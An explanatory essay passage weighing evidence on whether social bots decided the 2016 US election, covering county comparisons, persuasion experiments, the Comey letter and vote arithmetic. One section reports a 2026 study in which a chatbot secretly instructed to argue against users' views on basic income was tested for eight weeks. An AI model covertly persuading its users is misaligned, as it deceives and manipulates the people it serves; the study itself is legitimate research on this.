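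The second explanation seems to conflict with the Oxford group's finding that pro-Trump hashtags far outnumbered pro-Clinton ones. Fujiwara and colleagues sorted tweets by which politicians the sender followed and, separately, by whether the wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. By these measures, tweets that mentioned Trump were 70 per cent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. The Oxford group counted #Trump as support, but many people who typed his name disliked him.

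This evidence doesn't show what effect the bots had. Fujiwara and colleagues compare counties with more and less Twitter use, and bots were present on Twitter in every county. Pro-Trump bots could have won him a few votes on a platform that lost him more, and the estimate would be the same. The researchers say that they cannot separate the effects of particular content, such as misinformation or posts by foreign governments. A comparison between counties also cannot detect anything that affected the whole country equally, such as television coverage of Trump's tweets. The result is still evidence against the broader claim that Twitter won Trump the election.

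### What deliberate persuasion achieves

Campaigns spend billions of dollars trying to change votes, but experiments have found little average effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections. Bail and colleagues summarise the average effect on voters' choice of candidate as "precisely zero". Another group pooled 59 experiments on political advertisements and estimated a shift of 0.7 percentage points in vote choice, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bail and colleagues argue that if American professionals find persuasion this hard, foreigners writing in a second language should find it harder. Eady and colleagues suggest that effects like 0.7 points are an upper limit on what the IRA could have achieved.

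That upper limit is uncertain because the experiments on campaign contact do not test disguised messages. Viewers can discount an advertisement because they know it is meant to win their vote. A troll account or a bot passes for an ordinary person, and Ruck argues that this false trustworthiness made the IRA's messages more potent than openly political advertisements. The experiments are still a reasonable starting point, and anyone who thinks that a stranger's retweet was more persuasive than a professional campaign's letters, calls and visits needs evidence for it.

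Getting people to vote is a different task from changing their minds. Randomised trials have found that canvassers who urge people to vote clearly raise turnout, and Fujiwara and colleagues cite two studies in which messages on social networks affected turnout. If bots had any effect, it was therefore more likely to be on turnout than on vote choice, though the browsing study by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler was too imprecise to distinguish a meaningful increase in turnout from none.

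The same three researchers and three others tested the step between reading and voting in an experiment, described in their 2020 article *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. Reading a false story made people more likely to believe it, but the researchers could not find that it changed much else. This makes sense if most people who believe a lurid story about a candidate already disliked her. The experiment tested only brief exposure, though, and a month of such stories might have a larger effect.

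### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The newest experiment on hidden automated persuasion used a far more capable machine than any bot of 2016. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and plan trips, and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

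| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95 per cent interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The chatbot raised basic income, the subject of its hidden argument, in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded by it. The group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying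 to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments, which paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation, overstate the effect of chatbots in ordinary life. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Neither of these figures applies to 2016. The 21 points came from a sustained exchange in which the chatbot answered each person's own objections, whereas bots in 2016 were bad at conversation and mostly reposted other people's short messages, which a reader could scroll past in a second.

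The 1-point effect looks more comparable because the persuasion was hidden and thinly spread, but the circumstances differed. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week with an assistant they had come to trust, and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions. The chatbot always argued against the user's view, whereas bots mostly echoed the views of people who already agreed with them. These differences suggest that a bot would have changed fewer minds about Trump and Clinton, on whom most voters had strong opinions.

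However, the chatbot talked privately with one person at a time. Woolley and Guilbeault thought that bots mattered mainly in public, by making a candidate look popular and attracting journalists' attention, and an experiment on private conversations cannot test that.

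## What it would take to say bots decided the election

Bots decided the election if Clinton would have won without them. Nobody can observe the 2016 election without bots, so anyone who makes the claim has to estimate how it would have gone.

The phrase "without them" also needs a definition. Removing only the pro-Trump bots is different from removing all bots, and an operator who lost his bots might have spent the money on advertisements instead. A fair definition is that Twitter closes every social bot account on both sides at the start of September 2016, and everyone else carries on as before.

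### Contributing, being necessary and being the main cause

Suppose that Trump wins a state by 10,000 votes, and that five things moved the margin in his favour: a scandal by 60,000 votes, an advertisement by 15,000, bots by 12,000, rain in the cities by 11,000 and a bad speech by Clinton by 2,000. Without the bots he loses by 2,000, so the bots decided the state. By the same test, the scandal, the advertisement and the rain each decided it too. The speech helped him, but he would have won without it. If "decided" means "was the main cause", only the scandal qualifies.

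People who say that bots "could have changed the outcome" usually mean that Trump might not have won without them. In a race this close, the same is true of almost anything, large or small, that lost Clinton a few votes, as the Benton Institute's *FBI Director James Comey had an outsize effect on media coverage* notes. The Conversation lists a few such factors, including Clinton's neglect of Wisconsin and Michigan and a campaign that used 60 per cent of its advertisements to attack Trump.

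A writer for Mother Jones rejects this way of thinking. He argues that the race was not close until FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress about Clinton's emails, and that no bad speech or badly placed advertisement could have lost her the lead she had before. Even if he is right about the main cause, something much smaller could still have been necessary for Trump's victory once the letter had made the race close.

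### The director's letter as a comparison

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the vote, Comey wrote to Congress that the FBI was reviewing newly found emails that might bear on its investigation of Clinton's private server. On 6 November he announced that they justified no new action. The letter dominated the news for days, and pollsters were interviewing voters before and after it. If analysts can measure the effect of any campaign event, they should be able to measure the effect of this letter.

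Estimates of the Comey letter's effect range from zero to four points. According to The Conversation, the statistician Nate Silver thought the letter gained Trump at least one point and possibly four. Trump won each of the three deciding states by less than one point. The Mother Jones writer estimates that Clinton lost three points because of the letter. International Business Times' *Hillary Clinton would be president were it not for Comey email probe* reports that Sam Wang, who forecast the election at Princeton, estimated a four-point swing, about half of which lasted.

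Irizarry (2017), in *Data on the Comey Effect*, found that Comey's letter had little or no effect on the national polls and suspected that an announcement about rising health insurance premiums had mattered more. Political scientists writing in the Star Tribune modelled the polls from 1 July to the eve of the vote, allowing for the economy, the president's approval rating, the conventions, the debates and the amount of media coverage. They concluded that changes in support came largely from things other than the letter.

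The *2016 Election Polling Report* by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, averaged five national tracking polls and found that Clinton's lead began to shrink on about 24 October. Because tracking polls include interviews from several days earlier, the decline may have started on the 22nd or 23rd, nearly a week before the Comey letter. The five polls also disagreed. One showed her support collapsing in late October and then recovering, while another showed it rising and then tapering off.

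The researchers analysed every national poll since 1 September, allowing for trends over time and differences in polling method, and found an immediate drop of about two points for Clinton after the letter. The drop faded before election day, and they called the evidence that the letter tipped the race "at best mixed".

Wang (2016), in *The Comey effect*, considers the matter settled. In a note added in 2017, he objected that methods which smooth the polls over time hide sudden changes, and that anyone can cast doubt on an obvious effect by choosing a method with large error bars. His objection to smoothing is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the decline seems to have begun before the letter.

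Bots are much harder to assess this way because they were active all year, so there is no "before" to compare with an "after". For the same reason, AAPOR's researchers write that it is unclear how polls alone could measure the effects of fake news and Russian interference, which emerged gradually. Specialists cannot agree within four points on the effect of a dated event that filled the front pages, so polls will not reveal a half-point effect from bots.

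### The number of voters needed

Clinton would have won Michigan if 5,353 of Trump's voters had chosen her instead, since each switch moves the margin by two votes. She needed 11,375 switches in Wisconsin and 22,147 in Pennsylvania, for a total of 38,875 across the three states. If bots worked only by bringing out Trump supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, they would have had to bring out 77,747 of them.

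The figure of 38,875 assumes that bots changed exactly enough votes in each state. Nothing suggests that their operators targeted voters so precisely, and the Indiana group found no sign that bots systematically posed as residents of close states. If bots had the same effect everywhere, they would have had to switch 0.38 per cent of all voters to decide Wisconsin, where Trump's percentage margin was the largest of the three states. That is about 53,000 people in the three states and 520,000 across the country.

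A Pew Research Center survey gives some indication of how many voters bots could have switched. Pew questioned voters in August or October and called 1,254 of them back after the election, according to AAPOR. Eleven per cent had voted differently from what they had first told Pew, mostly by moving from "undecided" or a minor candidate. Only 0.4 per cent, about five people, had moved from Clinton to Trump.

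About 13.9 million people voted in the three states, according to the *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results*. If they used Twitter at the same rate as other adults, 21 per cent, about 2.9 million of them were on it. If the 11 per cent is roughly the share of voters who were persuadable, about 322,000 of those Twitter users were persuadable.

| Share of the persuadable voters who saw bots' posts and switched to Trump because of them (net) | Persuadable voters who had to see the posts, if the effect fell exactly where it was needed | The same, if the effect was equal in all three states |
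|---|---|---|
| 20% | 194,000 | 266,000 |
| 10% | 389,000 | 533,000 |
| 5% | 778,000 | 1.07 million |
| 1% | 3.9 million | 5.3 million |

Only the 20 per cent row fits within the 322,000 available. Even there, pro-Trump bots would have had to reach between 60 and 83 per cent of the persuadable Twitter users in the three states and win over one in five of those they reached. Because the requirement is net, they would also have had to make up for every voter whom pro-Clinton bots won over or whom they themselves put off.

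Experiments on political advertisements found an average shift of 0.7 percentage points in vote choice, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If every voter on Twitter in the three states had seen bots' posts and shifted by that much, about 20,000 would have switched, roughly half the number Trump needed.

Bots could have changed the result a little more easily through turnout. If Trump's voters in the three states used Twitter at the average rate, about 1.4 million of them were on it, though the real number was probably lower because Twitter's users were young. One in eighteen of those users would have had to vote only because of bots. Discouraging Clinton's supporters from voting would have worked equally well. Of 104 nonvoters in Pew's survey, 44 per cent had favoured her and 27 per cent Trump, but the survey cannot show why they did not vote.

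These sums leave out people the bots reached indirectly, through the press or through friends who used Twitter, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there were.

### Is 3.23 points a believable size?

The figure of 3.23 percentage points is many times larger than the effect needed to decide the election. Each point one candidate gains in the two-party vote is a point the other loses, so a shift of 3.23 points moves the margin by about 6.5, more than the highest estimate for the effect of Comey's letter.

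If the sign in the economists' calculation is right, Trump would have won about 52 per cent of the two-party vote without bots. The same shift in every state's official results would also have given him Colorado, Minnesota, Nevada, New Hampshire, Virginia and the statewide vote in Maine, raising his total from 306 electors to 350.

The press reported the effect with the opposite sign, which has stranger implications. If that were right, Clinton would have won Florida, North Carolina, Arizona and Georgia without bots, as well as the three deciding states, for a total of 349 electors. She would also have led the two-party popular vote by nearly nine points, while her average poll lead during the campaign ranged from about two points to eight, according to The Conversation.

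The number of votes per bot is also implausible. The two candidates received 128.8 million votes between them, and 3.23 per cent of that is about 4.2 million. The economists counted 1,754 bots, so each would have had to shift about 2,400 votes. The revised calculation by Gorodnichenko and colleagues gives 3.62 points, or 4.7 million votes, and their final sample contains 705,262 tweets by bots. That is more than six votes per tweet, even counting tweets sent after the election. They certainly missed some bots, but the ratio would fall to one vote per hundred tweets only if they had missed more than 99 per cent of the bots' tweets.

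Even if the estimate of 3.23 points is too large, a much smaller effect in Trump's favour could still have decided the election. About 0.4 points of the two-party vote, an eighth of that estimate, was enough to decide Wisconsin.

### Reasons for caution

Bots worked for both candidates, so even the direction of their net effect is in doubt. The Oxford group found that most automated election traffic favoured Trump, but according to the only calculation that converts bot activity into votes, bots helped Clinton. That calculation is weak, but nobody has produced a better one with the opposite result.

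Nobody knows who ran most of the bots. This matters for assigning blame and for estimating what would have happened without the bots, though a tweet affects a voter in the same way whoever programmed the bot. Closing a network that a company ran for money would have removed its messages, but if Trump's volunteers ran the network, many of them would have kept posting by hand.

The people most likely to see pro-Trump bots already supported him, so the table above counts only persuadable voters. Twitter's users were also younger than the electorate. They made up only a fifth of adults, so an effect measured among them has to be divided by about five before it can be compared with a state's margin.

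Scholars mention missing data more than any other obstacle. MIT Sloan's *New MIT paper published in "Science" outlines plan to fight election interference* (2019) attributes the disagreement about social media manipulation to a lack of real data, which leaves researchers to rely on their own beliefs about how far the manipulation reached and how well it worked. A literature review by the Social Science Research Council found little to no evidence that Russian manipulation on social media directly influenced any result in 2016, but warned that such campaigns can seriously harm democracies. The review concerns foreign interference, so it does not cover the many bots that Americans may have run.

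### Replies to the cautious view

The most common defense of the claim that bots decided the election is that a small effect was enough. That is correct, so the fact that bots are weak persuaders is not a good reason to dismiss the claim. But the argument only shows that bots could have mattered, and it applies equally to anything that lost Clinton a few votes. Showing that bots did decide the election still requires an estimate of the effect's size and direction.

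A second reply is that Twitter was the wrong place to look. Facebook had many more users and sent far more visitors to untrustworthy websites, so researchers who study only Twitter may miss most of what happened. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that social media made no difference. It does less to support the claim that bots decided the election, because the well-known counts of bots come from Twitter, and any large effect of Facebook would mostly have come from something other than bots.

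I think the strongest reply is that the studies were too small to detect an effect of the relevant size.

Researchers could compare Twitter users who saw bots' posts with similar users who did not. In a close race, they would need roughly 3.9/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* in the vote. To change the result, an equal effect across the country had to switch 0.38 per cent of all voters, or about 1.8 per cent of those on Twitter if nobody else was affected. Detecting a difference of 0.018 would take about 12,000 people in each group. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce that number several-fold, but the panel that Eady and colleagues used had only 1,496 members in total, and nobody had assigned them to see more or fewer posts.

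Null results from samples of that size make a huge effect unlikely, but they cannot rule out a tiny effect for or against Trump, so they cannot support the claim that bots elected him.

### Research that could answer the question

In August 2019 Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out a plan for measuring such effects in the journal *Science*. Aral's principle, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *How will Russian manipulation affect the 2020 election?* (2019), is that "you cannot manage what you do not measure". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the plan as four steps:

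1. Catalogue who was exposed to manipulation, and to which messages.
2. Combine those records with data on how people voted.
3. Estimate how far the messages changed behaviour.
4. Add up the changes to see what they did to the result.

Only the platforms have the records needed for the first step, which show what appeared on each person's screen. Outsiders can reconstruct what the accounts a person followed had posted, as Eady and colleagues did. The second step is easier for turnout than for vote choice, because American voter files record whether a person voted but not for whom. To study vote choice, researchers have to ask people or use local election results.

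The third step requires that some people, by chance, saw fewer bots than others. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also call for randomised trials, run with the platforms' cooperation, to distinguish between people who follow a bot themselves and people who see its messages because a friend passes them on.

A platform could hide known bots from a random half of its users instead of sending propaganda to random voters. Platforms remove bots anyway, so this wouldn't deprive anyone of anything. But the two halves would still interact. Users who saw no bots would still see people's retweets of bot posts and trending topics that bots had helped create, so the comparison would understate the effect. Hiding bots from everyone in some cities and no one in others would reduce this problem, but it would take many cities.

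Aral and Eckles, quoted by InsideSources, warned that companies may struggle to count exposures for people who have deleted their accounts, or who saw content that others have since deleted. They said well-intentioned privacy rules could also get in the way. Neither believes that Russian interference decided the 2016 election. They proposed the research because nobody had the evidence to show whether it did.

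Researchers' access to platform data has since improved in some places and worsened in others. During the 2020 campaign, Meta, Facebook's owner, let outside academics run randomised experiments on users who had agreed to take part, though none of the experiments removed bots. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request unpublished data from large platforms to study risks within the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

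The European rules don't cover the 2016 American election, and an experiment on X today would measure the effect of today's bots, many of which can hold a conversation. To apply the four steps to 2016, researchers would need Twitter's records of which tweets it showed to whom that autumn. The company has never released them, and nobody outside it knows whether they still exist.
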